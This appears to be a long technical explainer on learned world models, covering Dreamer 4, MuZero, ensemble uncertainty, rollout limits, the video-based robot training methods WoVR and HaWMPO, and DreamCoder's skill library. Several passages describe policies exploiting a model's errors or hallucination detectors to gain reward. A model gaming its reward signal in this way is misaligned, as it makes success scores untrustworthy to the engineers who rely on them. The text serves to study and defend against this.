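A person played inside Dreamer 4 to test whether it responds correctly to actions. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best rival model, Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that the player had not built. It seems to have predicted what usually appears in such videos instead of what this player's actions would cause. Dreamer 4's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, though, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or turn into something else.

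Hafner and colleagues also trained the model with key and mouse records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video. It still got 85% of the accuracy gain that the full records provide, on one measure of image quality. When they withheld all the records from two regions of the game with their own landscapes and blocks, the model got 76% of the gain there. It had therefore learned something general about the effects of actions, although it had watched videos of those regions. The test compared the model's predictions with real recordings, so it covered only actions that human players had taken.

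### Three phases of training

The first phase is training on video. In the second, Hafner and colleagues tell the network which of 20 tasks the player is doing, such as mining a log, and add two small output networks called *heads*. The policy head learns to predict the player's next actions, a method called *behavioural cloning*. The reward head learns to predict when the player completes the task.

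Two precautions keep the model from overestimating the agent's chances of success. First, the part of the network that predicts the world has no access to the task. Otherwise it might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to mine diamonds, whatever the agent does. The second precaution concerns the training clips, half of which show a player succeeding at a task because successes are rare in ordinary play. Hafner and colleagues train the policy head, but not the dynamics model, on these clips, because the dynamics model would then predict success too often.

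The third phase is imagination training. Each rollout starts from a recorded situation in the real game and uses no further data from it. The policy head chooses actions, the dynamics model predicts what follows, and the reward head predicts the reward. A new *value head* estimates the reward still to come after the rollout ends, and learns from the predicted rewards and its own estimates for later steps.

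The learning rule makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value head had estimated and less likely if it turned out worse, regardless of the size of the difference. A penalty also discourages the policy from moving far from the cloned one. Hafner and colleagues chose the rule so that all tasks count equally, and the penalty to keep behaviour reasonable. Both probably also make it harder for the policy to exploit the model's errors. A large overestimate of reward affects the policy no more than a small one, and the model has the most data on actions that resemble human play.

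Dreamer 4's discount factor is 0.997, so its effective horizon is about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play, but getting a diamond takes 20 minutes. Its designers therefore give the agent a fixed list of 25 subtasks, beginning with logs, planks and a crafting table and ending with the diamond. Imagination training teaches the agent how to carry out each subtask, but the long-term plan comes from the designers. Hafner and colleagues identify automatic discovery of such subtasks as future work.

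### Results in the real game

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes of real Minecraft. The agent started each episode in a random world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which an agent obtained each item.

| Item | Cloning from scratch | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Dreamer 4 before imagination | Dreamer 4 after imagination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
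| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | 0.7 |

Hafner and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, to imitate the players. VPT, an older OpenAI agent that had learned by imitation from 270,000 hours of web videos, never made even a wooden pickaxe in this test.

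Much of Dreamer 4's advantage appears before imagination training. Cloning from scratch produced an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes, compared with 16.9% for cloning on top of the world model. Learning to predict video evidently gave the network features also useful for choosing actions, though the world model was also trained on more of the recordings than the agent trained from scratch. Imagination training then raised the rate to 29.0%. It made no clear difference to the easy items but shortened the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

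The headline diamond result is much weaker evidence. The 0.7% rate comes from only seven successful episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%. If imagination had made no difference, there would have been less than a 1% chance of all seven successes coming from the agent that had it. Imagination therefore probably helped, but even in episodes where the agent made an iron pickaxe, it found a diamond only about once in 40.

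### Whether practice improves the model

Imagination training changes only the policy and value heads. The rest of the network, including everything that predicts Minecraft, stays frozen. The world model's accuracy therefore did not change, and the gain from 16.9% to 29.0% came from a better policy.

This is possible because the model contains information that the cloned policy does not use. The recordings show players wandering and making mistakes, and a policy that imitates them does the same. The model also predicts, at least roughly, where each action leads, so the learning algorithm can use rollouts to compare actions and keep the better ones. Imagining the glasses in Aronowitz and Lombrozo's example helps people in a similar way.

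Hafner and colleagues report that updating the whole network during imagination brings small further benefits but takes more computation. When they do this, they have to keep training the network on its original prediction tasks so that it doesn't lose those abilities. Any correction to the model still comes from the recordings, because a rollout contains no facts about Minecraft beyond those in the model and the starting situation.

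The storeroom robot shows what would happen if an agent treated rollouts as evidence. Its model gives a third push a 13% chance of success, while the real rate in the second storeroom was 23%. If the robot imagined a million third pushes, about 133,000 would succeed, which would give it a very precise estimate of the model's rate but bring it no closer to the real one.

Practice inside a model can indirectly improve the model if the agent then acts in the real world again. A better policy reaches situations the old one didn't, and the real outcomes there can correct the model. Dyna and Dreamer 3 benefit from this, but Dreamer 4 does not. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of corrective experience from the real world in future.

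### Planning without predicting observations

Dreamer 4 uses most of its capacity to predict what the screen will look like. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, predicts only what it needs for planning. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three connected networks. The first turns recent observations, such as the position on a Go board, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a value for that state and a probability for each action. The hidden state need not correspond to a real position or contain enough information to redraw the board.

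For training, the program takes a stretch of a game it has really played and encodes only the first position. It then feeds the actual moves into the model for five steps without showing it any more of the game. At each step, it compares three predictions with their targets:

loss = sum over steps of (reward error + value error + policy error)

A further small term discourages large weights. The target for the reward is the reward the program received. The target for the value is the final result in board games, and in Atari video games it is the real rewards over the next several steps plus an estimate from the program's own search. The target for the policy is the moves the search favoured. MuZero therefore learns from both real outcomes and its own planning, and it keeps playing new games as it improves.

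Before each move, MuZero searches 800 imagined continuations in board games and 50 in Atari. In chess and shogi it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program whose engineers had given it the rules, and in Go it slightly surpassed AlphaZero. It also beat the best previous learning program in 42 of 57 Atari games.

In Go, MuZero's learned model still worked well in much deeper searches than those used in training. MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, yet with up to 10 seconds it still performed as well as a search that used the true rules. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 continuations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate in Atari.

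### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero is trained to predict correct values, so one might expect its learned model to be value-equivalent. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What model does MuZero learn?*, using three simple environments whose true dynamics they could run. In Cart Pole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart; in Lunar Lander, it lands a spacecraft; and in the Atari game Breakout, it hits a ball at a wall of bricks. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, saving each agent at several points in training.

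The first test compared predicted and real rewards under the agent's own policy. The errors were close to zero over a step or two but grew steadily up to the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) that the model was trained to predict. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data.

To test the model on less familiar behaviour, He and colleagues went through every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and at every stage of training.

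Unlikely sequences include many bad ones, whose exact value hardly matters. He and colleagues therefore also tested each saved model on the same agent's policies from other stages of training. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that the agent learned later. This is a serious weakness for planning, because if a model underestimates a good policy's value, searching the model for longer will not correct the error. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

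In the last experiments, Jinke He and colleagues measured what the model contributes to planning. MuZero normally uses its value network to evaluate the end of each imagined continuation. They replaced those evaluations with random play inside the model. They also compared the normal search, guided by the policy network, with a "free" search that treated all actions as equally promising. Free search worked with the true dynamics, but with the learned model it did much worse in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy network guided the search, planning in the learned model improved modestly on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

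This test is harder than what MuZero faces in normal use. Random play is very unlike the behaviour that produced the training data, so the model has to evaluate the kind of policy on which it is least accurate. The experiment shows how little the model can do alone, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model contributes when combined with the value network.

Why, then, does MuZero play so well? He and colleagues point to the way it chooses what to explore. At each point in the search, it picks the action with the highest

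estimated value + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the probability that the policy network gives the action, N is the number of continuations explored from this point, n is the number that began with this action, and c is about 1.25. After 50 continuations, the second term is about 4.4 for an untried action with P = 0.5, but only 0.09 for one with P = 0.01. The search therefore seldom examines actions that the agent seldom takes, and those are the ones the model tends to misjudge.

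He and colleagues checked this explanation in Cart Pole early in training and found that the model's errors were smaller along the paths explored by the guided search than along those explored by the free search. AlphaZero used a policy network to save time, and in MuZero the network also keeps the search where the model is reliable. Dreamer 4's penalty for leaving the cloned policy probably has a similar effect. The drawback in both cases is that the agent rarely finds a good strategy far from what it already does.

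He et al. also speculate that the model may help mainly by improving how the network represents values and policies, rather than by supporting planning. Their three environments are too simple to settle whether this is true for Go, where deeper search clearly improved play. But the policy and value networks guided the search in Go as usual, so that improvement does not show that the model is accurate for unusual play either.

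### Agents of 2025 and 2026

Several newer agents address the problem that a policy changes while its model stays the same. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which trains robot policies in a model that predicts video frames and whether the task succeeded. A fixed model fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits, so World-VLA-Loop also trains the model on the updated policy's behaviour, restoring a step that Dreamer 4 leaves out.

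Horizon Imagination instead reduces the computation needed for rollouts. Diffusion models generate each frame by removing noise over several passes. Horizon Imagination denoises several future frames in parallel, which makes longer rollouts practical, although errors then have more time to compound.

Other agents use a model to choose actions rather than to train a policy. V-JEPA 2-AC, from Meta, compares possible robot actions by predicting the codes of future images without generating the images. This saves computation, but people can no longer spot impossible events by watching a rollout. The system works in new scenes, but only with a type of robot included in its training data. WLA-0 learns to predict future frames alongside its actions, but its engineers can remove the frame predictor after training. Frame prediction then serves only to improve the features that the policy uses, much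 as He and colleagues suspect of MuZero's model.

### What success in the real task establishes

Dreamer 4 made iron pickaxes in the real game far more often after practising in its model, and the difference is too large to be chance. The model must therefore have ranked actions correctly often enough, in the situations its rollouts covered, for the policy to improve on balance. Judging a model only by how its videos look would not test this.

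But an overall success rate is weak evidence about individual predictions. Dreamer 4's model may have misled the policy on some tasks and helped it more on others. The rate also depends on the features learned from video, the penalty that keeps the policy close to human play, and the list of subtasks. Only the comparison with and without imagination isolates the effect of the model's rollouts. MuZero is the clearest example of the problem, because He and colleagues' agents did well at tasks in which a free search of the same model failed completely.

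Frequent contact with the world can hide a model's errors too. A robot that replans after every small movement sees the real result each time and discards the rest of its old plan, so it can succeed even if its longer predictions are poor. Wu and colleagues describe a benchmark, ARC-Bench, that varies how often the agent replans and checks whether the model's ranking of possible actions matches how well those actions actually turn out. Checking the ranking requires real outcomes for actions the agent would not have chosen, which neither Dreamer 4's recordings nor its success rate can provide.

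## Experiments on when to trust a learned model

An agent that trains on its model's predictions sees few real outcomes to check them against, so engineers rely on signals computed from the model itself or from experience the agent already has. They use some of these signals to estimate where the model is likely to be wrong, and others to limit the harm its errors do.

### Disagreement between models

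The most common signal comes from an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained to predict the same thing, each on its own random resample of the recorded experience. In situations that the data cover well, the networks have to fit the same facts, so their predictions are similar. Their predictions usually scatter elsewhere, because the data do little to constrain them.

Each network also predicts how much the outcome varies by chance. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, the world is probably noisy there, and more data would not remove the noise. If they predict different outcomes, data are probably missing. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, measure this disagreement by comparing the networks two at a time. When two networks predict averages μ₁ and μ₂ with the same spread σ, their measure comes to

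disagreement = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (8σ²)

and the program averages it over all pairs. Suppose three networks predict how far a box will slide when the storeroom robot pushes it, each with a spread of 2 centimetres.

| Situation | Predictions (cm) | Average | Real distance | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose box on the usual floor | 19, 20, 21 | 20 | 20 | 0.06 |
| Loose box on a ramp the robot has never used | 10, 20, 36 | 22 | 12 | 10.75 |
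| Box that someone has bolted to the usual floor | 19, 20, 21 | 20 | 0 | 0.06 |

The ensemble gives a clear warning about the ramp but none about the bolted box. The bolt is hidden from the camera and no box in the data had one, so all three networks treat the box as loose. A hundred networks would make the same mistake, and only a real push would expose it.

### Penalties for leaving the data

An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings cannot try the ramp to find out. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, describe two methods from 2020 that make such an agent pessimistic. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward:

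penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

where λ sets how cautious the agent is. MOReL instead ends a rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold, so the agent plans only where the data are good.

If the robot earns a point for every 10 centimetres a box moves, the ramp has the highest predicted reward at first, 2.2 against 2.0 for the other two pushes. With λ = 0.1, the ramp's figure falls to about 1.1 and the other two are 1.99. The robot no longer chooses the ramp, but it still rates the bolted box as highly as the loose one.

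If boxes had slid 36 centimetres on the ramp, the penalty would have been just as large, and the robot would have missed its best option. Sutton's exploring agent instead received a bonus for actions it had not tried recently. That bonus makes sense for an agent that can act in the world again and learn from the results, but an agent that can't would take the risk of an untried action without learning from it. Frauenknecht and colleagues warn that a penalty can hold back an agent that is still gathering experience, because it discourages visits to the places where more data would most improve the model.

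### Choosing the length of a rollout

Another precaution is to keep rollouts short, since errors compound. MBPO, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts its short rollouts from states the agent has already visited, so they aren't confined to the beginning of the task. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the agent can simulate a few steps from step 900 without having to predict the 900 before it. MBPO lengthens the rollouts on a fixed schedule during training, on the assumption that the model is improving.

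*Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (Bhatia, Thomas and Zilberstein, 2022) cites a 2018 argument by Nguyen and colleagues that rollouts should shrink during training rather than grow. They reason that even a rough model helps early on, when the agent has little real data, and that the agent later has enough real data to do without one.

Bhatia and colleagues had a second learning agent adjust the rollout length, which it could increase by half, halve or leave unchanged. It chose based on the remaining budget of real steps, the current rollout length, the policy's performance, and how far the model's predictions of total reward and episode length differed from the actual values in real episodes. The sign of the reward error shows whether the model is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

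In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, an agent that used no model scored −189 on average (closer to zero is better). Rollouts of 16 steps brought this to −166, and rollouts of 32 steps to −170. Schedules that lengthened the rollouts, shortened them, or did one and then the other all scored between −166 and −168, so the direction of change hardly mattered here. The learned controller reached −160. On Acrobot, a swinging two-part pendulum, it scored −131, compared with −141 for the best schedule. But the controller sets only the rollout length, and it had first practised on 2,000 complete training runs in simplified simulations of each task.

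### Stopping where the ensemble disagrees

A schedule gives every rollout the same length, although a model may be excellent in one place and useless in another. Frauenknecht and colleagues' algorithm, MACURA, stops each rollout separately, when it reaches a state where the ensemble disagrees too much. They justify this with a theorem about rollouts that stay inside a region where the model's probabilities are never off by more than δ (in total-variation distance). With a largest possible reward of 1,

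real return ≥ imagined return − 2δ(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …)

with one term in the bracket for each step. If δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, ten-step rollouts can overstate the return by at most about 1 point out of a possible 9.6. For 100 steps, the figure is 54 points out of 63. So even inside the region MACURA caps its rollouts, at ten steps.

The theorem requires the model's real error, which the agent does not have, so the algorithm uses disagreement instead. Each batch of rollouts starts from states the agent has visited. After the first step of each batch, the algorithm finds the level of disagreement that 95% of the predictions fall below. The limit on disagreement is the average of this level over all batches so far, multiplied by a factor ξ that engineers choose for each task.

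On standard simulated walking and running robots, MACURA generally learned faster than MBPO, and it often performed better in the end than an agent that learned without a model. But the factor ξ needs tuning. On a simulated humanoid, a high value let the agent exploit the model, and a very low one also destabilised learning, probably because the agent then trained on too narrow a range of situations. Using a different formula for disagreement made learning fail completely.

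MACURA's method of setting its threshold also has a weakness. With ξ = 1, roughly 95% of first steps pass, regardless of how accurate the model is. The threshold can identify where the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are higher than usual, but not whether they are too low overall.

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors that build up slowly. The usual procedure picks one network from the ensemble at random for each step, which mixes the networks' disagreement into the rollout as if it were chance variation in the world. The paper's method, Infoprop, estimates the two separately and removes most of the disagreement from the predicted state. It then adds up the uncertainty caused by the model's errors, measured in bits. A rollout ends if one step adds too much uncertainty or if the total passes a limit, set at the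 amount that 100 very precise steps would add. If a very precise step adds 0.02 bits, for example, the limit is 2 bits, and a rollout whose steps each add 0.1 bits ends after 20 steps.

In a test on a simulated one-legged robot, Infoprop produced rollouts of up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO, and its predicted states stayed closer to the real ones. An agent trained this way matched or beat MACURA on several tasks but learned unstably on the humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect the cause is how the rest of the agent handles fast-changing data. Infoprop also assumes that the ensemble's average prediction is right wherever the agent uses it. The bolted box breaks this assumption, and a longer rollout would carry the mistake further.

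### Robots that practise in predicted video

By 2026, engineers were applying the same ideas to robots whose world models generate video. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy, trained by imitating demonstrations, that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. It then improves the policy inside a video model with about 5 billion weights, using a small classifier to detect from the predicted frames whether the task has succeeded. The learning algorithm compares a group of rollouts and makes the actions in the better ones more likely.

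Here, *hallucination* means that the model's video systematically departs from what would really happen, for example by showing a firm grasp where the real gripper would miss. If the classifier counts the imagined grasp as a success, the policy learns to miss in the same way.

WoVR has three defences. The video model always receives the first real frame of the episode along with the most recent frames, which keeps the scene from drifting. Some rollouts start near the point where the original policy usually begins to fail, so the model has to predict only the decisive moments. The researchers choose this point once for each task rather than for each recording. Halfway through, the improved policy collects new experience, and the researchers train the model further on it.

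They tested WoVR on LIBERO, a benchmark of manipulation tasks in a conventional physics simulator. The simulator served as the real world. The policies began with one demonstration per task. Each of the three training methods below could use 2,500 recorded attempts per group of ten tasks. The first method learned directly from these attempts. The other two used the attempts to train a video model. WMPO, an earlier method, then treated that model as an ordinary simulator. The table gives success rates in percent.

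| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| Direct practice in LIBERO | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

On the long tasks, WMPO gained nothing, as one would expect if errors compound. WoVR more than doubled the success rate but still failed nearly two times in three. When the policies began with the full set of demonstrations, imitation alone reached a success rate of 88.1% and WoVR reached 96.0%.

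Jiang and colleagues removed two of the defences, one at a time, on the Spatial and Object tasks, where the full method averaged 82.5%. The average fell to 79.7% without the special starting points. Without the mid-course update, it was 75.8% when the model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy and 77.5% when it trained on 2,500. The full method also used 2,500 attempts, but the improved policy made the last 1,000. Those attempts added 6.7 points, compared with 1.7 for another 1,000 by the original policy, so it matters a good deal which policy collects the data for repairing a model.

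The researchers also trained policies for two physical robot arms and ran 30 trials per task. The table gives the number of successes.

| Arm and task | Imitation only | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka: banana onto a plate | 11 | 17 | 26 |
| Franka: bread into a toaster | 21 | 23 | 27 |
| Franka: open a drawer | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| Piper: fold a towel | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Piper: cube into a hole | 7 | 8 | 10 |
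| Piper: tomato into a box | 4 | 6 | 10 |

On the Franka arm, WoVR's lead over imitation and WMPO is probably real. On the Piper arm, which has noisier sensing and control, WoVR beat imitation by 12 successes in 90 trials and WMPO by 9, though the lead over WMPO could easily be luck. A different starting policy on the same arm improved from a 34.4% success rate to 56.7%.

### Scoring predictions for hallucination

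WoVR tries to make hallucinations rarer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, accept that they will occur and train another network to detect them. The detector looks at eight predicted frames, the robot's actions, the current image and the first image of the episode, and gives a score H between 0 and 1. To train it, the researchers had the video model predict what followed recorded actions. They compared the result with the recording, using measures of appearance, depth and motion, plus a general score for image quality. Once trained, the detector needs no recording of the true outcome, so it can score rollouts. The policy then receives

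adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × original reward

with α = 0.3 in most tests. A success with a hallucination score of 0.8 therefore earns 0.76 instead of 1.

This discount affects learning only when a group of rollouts contains successes with different scores, because the learning algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's spread. If one rollout in a group of eight earns 0.76 for a hallucinated success and the other seven earn nothing, the division cancels the discount, and the policy moves towards the hallucination just as far as it would for a reward of 1.

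After 200 training steps in LIBERO, the detector raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on Spatial and from 49.6% to 52.2% on Object, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on Goal. With α = 1, success on Goal rose to 66.2%. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that Goal needs a stronger penalty. They may be right, but they found the better setting by measuring success in LIBERO itself, the kind of test the method is meant to make less necessary.

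The versions without the detector also serve as the comparison's "WoVR" baseline, a reproduction that omits the mid-course update. This baseline scored 49.6% on Object, whereas Jiang and colleagues reported 76.2% for WoVR without the update, starting from a nearly identical policy. Training details evidently matter more than the detector does, so ranking the two methods by their published figures would be unwise.

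On a physical G1 robot, each policy made 20 attempts to put a tissue in a box and 20 to put headphones on a stand. Imitation alone succeeded 27 times in 40, the reproduced WoVR 29 and HaWMPO 32. Two equally good policies would differ by three or more successes about half the time, so these trials are weak evidence of which method is better. Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

The separate test of the detector is more convincing. People labelled 50 predicted clips, 18 of them as hallucinated. Given one clip of each kind, the detector would score the hallucinated one higher about 94% of the time (with a plausible range of 86% to 99%). Choosing the clip with lower image quality would identify the hallucinated one only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the others. This is worrying for anyone who judges a world model by how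 crisp its videos are. Oddly, image quality still makes up a quarter of the score the detector learns to predict.

The detector is itself a network trained on a limited set of recordings, so its accuracy on 50 clips from LIBERO may not hold for the clips that a much-changed policy would produce. A policy that learns to exploit errors in both the video model and the detector would receive full reward.

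### Repairing a model from preferences

People can often see that a prediction is impossible even if they could not perform the task themselves. RENEW uses such judgements to correct the model. A person compares two predicted outcomes and picks the more realistic one, and training adjusts the model to agree. For single steps, the model's implied probability that a person will prefer outcome 1 is

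p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model gives to the two outcomes. Suppose a model of a maze gives a probability of 0.6 to walking through a wall and 0.2 to stopping at it. It then implies only a 25% chance that a person will call stopping more realistic. When the person does, training shifts probability from the first outcome to the second.

People comparing two routes must be asked which is more realistic. If they are asked which is better, they might choose one that reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and the label would then reward the model's error.

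One comparison carries little information because it concerns only the ratio of two probabilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million labels to train a model from scratch to roughly the accuracy they got from 1,000 observed steps. RENEW therefore starts from an existing model and collects labels mostly for states where an ensemble's predictions disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for labels on randomly chosen states. In 20-by-20 mazes, RENEW reached 94.9% and random selection reached 93.2%. In Sokoban, 100,000 labels on random states made the model worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third.

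Choosing questions by disagreement did not always help. It made little difference for models trained from scratch, perhaps because they are uncertain everywhere. On MountainCar and Acrobot, choosing questions at random produced better models when training took many small steps, although on Acrobot RENEW did better with fewer, larger steps.

No robots or people took part in these experiments. A program that knew the true rules supplied every label without error, so the model was in effect learning indirectly from those rules. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement, but did not test whether agents trained in the repaired models behaved better. A human labeller could spot some errors on which all the networks agree, such as one solid object passing through another, but RENEW is unlikely to present these for labelling because it selects cases by how much the networks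 disagree. A labeller also could not tell whether a box is bolted down if the picture does not show it.

### Predicted success and real success

The most direct test of a learned simulator is to run several policies both in it and in reality, then compare the results. The robot trials above compare policies with one another in reality, but do not show how well the model predicted each one's success. Jiang and colleagues plotted imagined and actual success together while training in LIBERO. Before the mid-course update, imagined success could keep rising while actual success lagged behind. After the update, the two curves moved closer together. So the model's scores became less reliable as the policy moved away from the one that had produced the training data, much as He and colleagues found with MuZero.

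Such a gap could come from the video model or from the classifier that judges the frames, since both are learned and imagined success depends on both. A perfect video judged by a lenient classifier would give the same curve as a false video judged by a strict one.

A simulator's predictions can also correlate closely with real results and still be a poor guide for training. Suppose five policies actually succeed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 80% of the time, and the simulator predicts 20%, 40%, 60%, 85% and 80%. The correlation is 0.98, but the simulator ranks the best two policies in the wrong order. Much of training consists of choosing between good policies with similar success rates, so a high correlation can be misleading if it comes mostly from including the bad ones. Conversely, a simulator that overstated every policy's success rate by 20 points would still rank them correctly, but it would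 be dangerous to use for deciding whether a robot is safe to deploy.

Real trials are also a noisy standard. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 70%, the better one will fail to score higher in nearly a quarter of comparisons with 30 trials per policy, and in about 6% of comparisons with 100 trials per policy. Testing a simulator's ranking of five similar policies could therefore take about 500 real trials, and engineers would have to repeat part of the work whenever they updated the model or the policies changed much.

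## Experiments on reusing learned abstractions

Engineers who doubt a world model can test it against real trials, though this takes effort. Agents increasingly also keep what they learn in a *skill library*, a store of procedures, lemmas or written rules extracted from past work for later use. Retrieving an old skill is easy, and the agent rarely rechecks whether it was correct.

### What it means for reuse to reinforce a skill

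Saying that reuse reinforces a skill can mean that the agent uses the skill increasingly often, or that the skill becomes more accurate because the agent corrects it when it fails. It can also mean *entrenchment*, in which the skill gains influence over later behaviour whether or not it becomes more accurate.

Suppose the storeroom robot has two procedures for freeing a stuck box. One works 60% of the time and the other 80%, and the robot always retrieves the procedure with the most past successes. If its first success comes from the weaker procedure, it will never use the other one after that. After 1,000 boxes, the weaker procedure has about 600 recorded successes, but it still works only 60% of the time. A procedure can therefore become entrenched through frequent use without becoming more reliable.

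### How DreamCoder builds a library

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) presents the classic system of this kind, which solves tasks by writing short programs. A task might consist of 15 lists of numbers, each paired with its sorted version. DreamCoder starts with a few basic functions and repeats a cycle of three phases.

In the *wake* phase, DreamCoder looks for programs that solve each task. A neural network uses the task's examples to estimate which functions the solution needs, and DreamCoder then tries programs from most to least likely. It keeps up to five solutions per task.

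In the *abstraction* phase, DreamCoder looks for fragments that several solutions share and adds the best ones to its library as new functions. A program that doubles every number in a list may look quite different from one that subtracts 1 from every number, although both apply some operation to each element. DreamCoder therefore rewrites its solutions in equivalent ways until the common part appears. This pair of programs has about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, but a compact data structure lets DreamCoder search them in minutes.

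In the *dreaming* phase, it trains the neural network. It assembles random programs from its library, runs them to produce new tasks, and solves those tasks with the same search it uses in the wake phase. The network then learns to predict the solutions. Half of the network's training examples come from these generated tasks and half from real ones.

DreamCoder decides which fragments to store by minimising a total *description length*:

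total length = length of the library + length of all solutions written with it

Suppose the library has 32 equally likely functions, so that naming one takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. The solutions found so far contain 1,000 function calls, or 5,000 bits, and one fragment of six calls recurs in k places. Storing the fragment as a new function costs six calls once, and every use then shrinks from six calls to one. But with 33 functions to choose from, every call now costs log₂ 33 ≈ 5.044 bits, so the new total is

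(1,000 + 6 − 5k) × 5.044

| Times the fragment recurs | Total length after storing it (bits) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,049 | +49 |
| 2 | 5,024 | +24 |
| 3 | 4,999 | −1 |
| 10 | 4,822 | −178 |

In this example, the fragment has to recur three times to offset the space needed to store it. DreamCoder's functions are not all equally likely, but the trade-off is the same. The rule favors brevity without testing for truth. The wake phase keeps false ideas out of the library, because a program counts as a solution only if it reproduces the examples when DreamCoder runs it.

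### What the library contributes

DreamCoder composed about 20 functions for working with lists. It first learned to filter a list, then used this to find the largest element, then the nth largest, and finally sorted lists by finding the nth largest element for each n. The sorting program takes five calls to functions in the learned library. The same program takes 32 calls when written in the basic functions, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find that version.

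A library speeds up a search by making solutions shorter, although it also adds options at each step. With 20 functions, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ ways to write a sequence of 12 calls. If adding five functions shortens the solution to five calls, there are only about 10 million possible sequences. The neural network narrows the search further by ruling out functions that look irrelevant to the task.

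DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. It had built its library of functions on a separate set of 128 tasks, so the functions were useful beyond the problems they came from.

Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder with parts removed. Across domains, the full version solved more new tasks than versions without the abstraction phase or the dreaming phase. It also outperformed versions that stored whole solutions as new functions without looking for common parts. The difference was largest in drawing pictures and planning block towers, where DreamCoder solved nearly all the new tasks and no alternative solved more than 60%.

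Deeper libraries, in which functions call other learned functions, were correlated with better performance (0.79). This is weaker evidence than the ablations because depth and performance both rise during training.

In another test, DreamCoder was given numerical data for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities and learned 93% of them. While learning them, it built vector operations and a general inverse-square pattern, which it used for both Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law of electric force. The transformer trained on planetary orbits never found Newton's law, but DreamCoder had a different problem to solve, because people had already picked out the relevant quantities by giving it numbers that obeyed each equation.

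With use, DreamCoder's library as a whole becomes better matched to the tasks DreamCoder encounters. The individual functions do not become more accurate, since a correct filter is correct from the start.

### Language models that ignored their own libraries

A large language model can write a function or a lemma on request, so several groups have built skill libraries around such models without DreamCoder's search for shared fragments. LEGO-Prover turns proofs in ordinary English into formal ones that the program Isabelle can check. One part attempts problems using lemmas retrieved from a library, while another proves new lemmas and adapts old ones. Its developers reported solving 45.5% of a set of competition problems, compared with 38.5% for a simpler method, and attributed the improvement to the reusable library.

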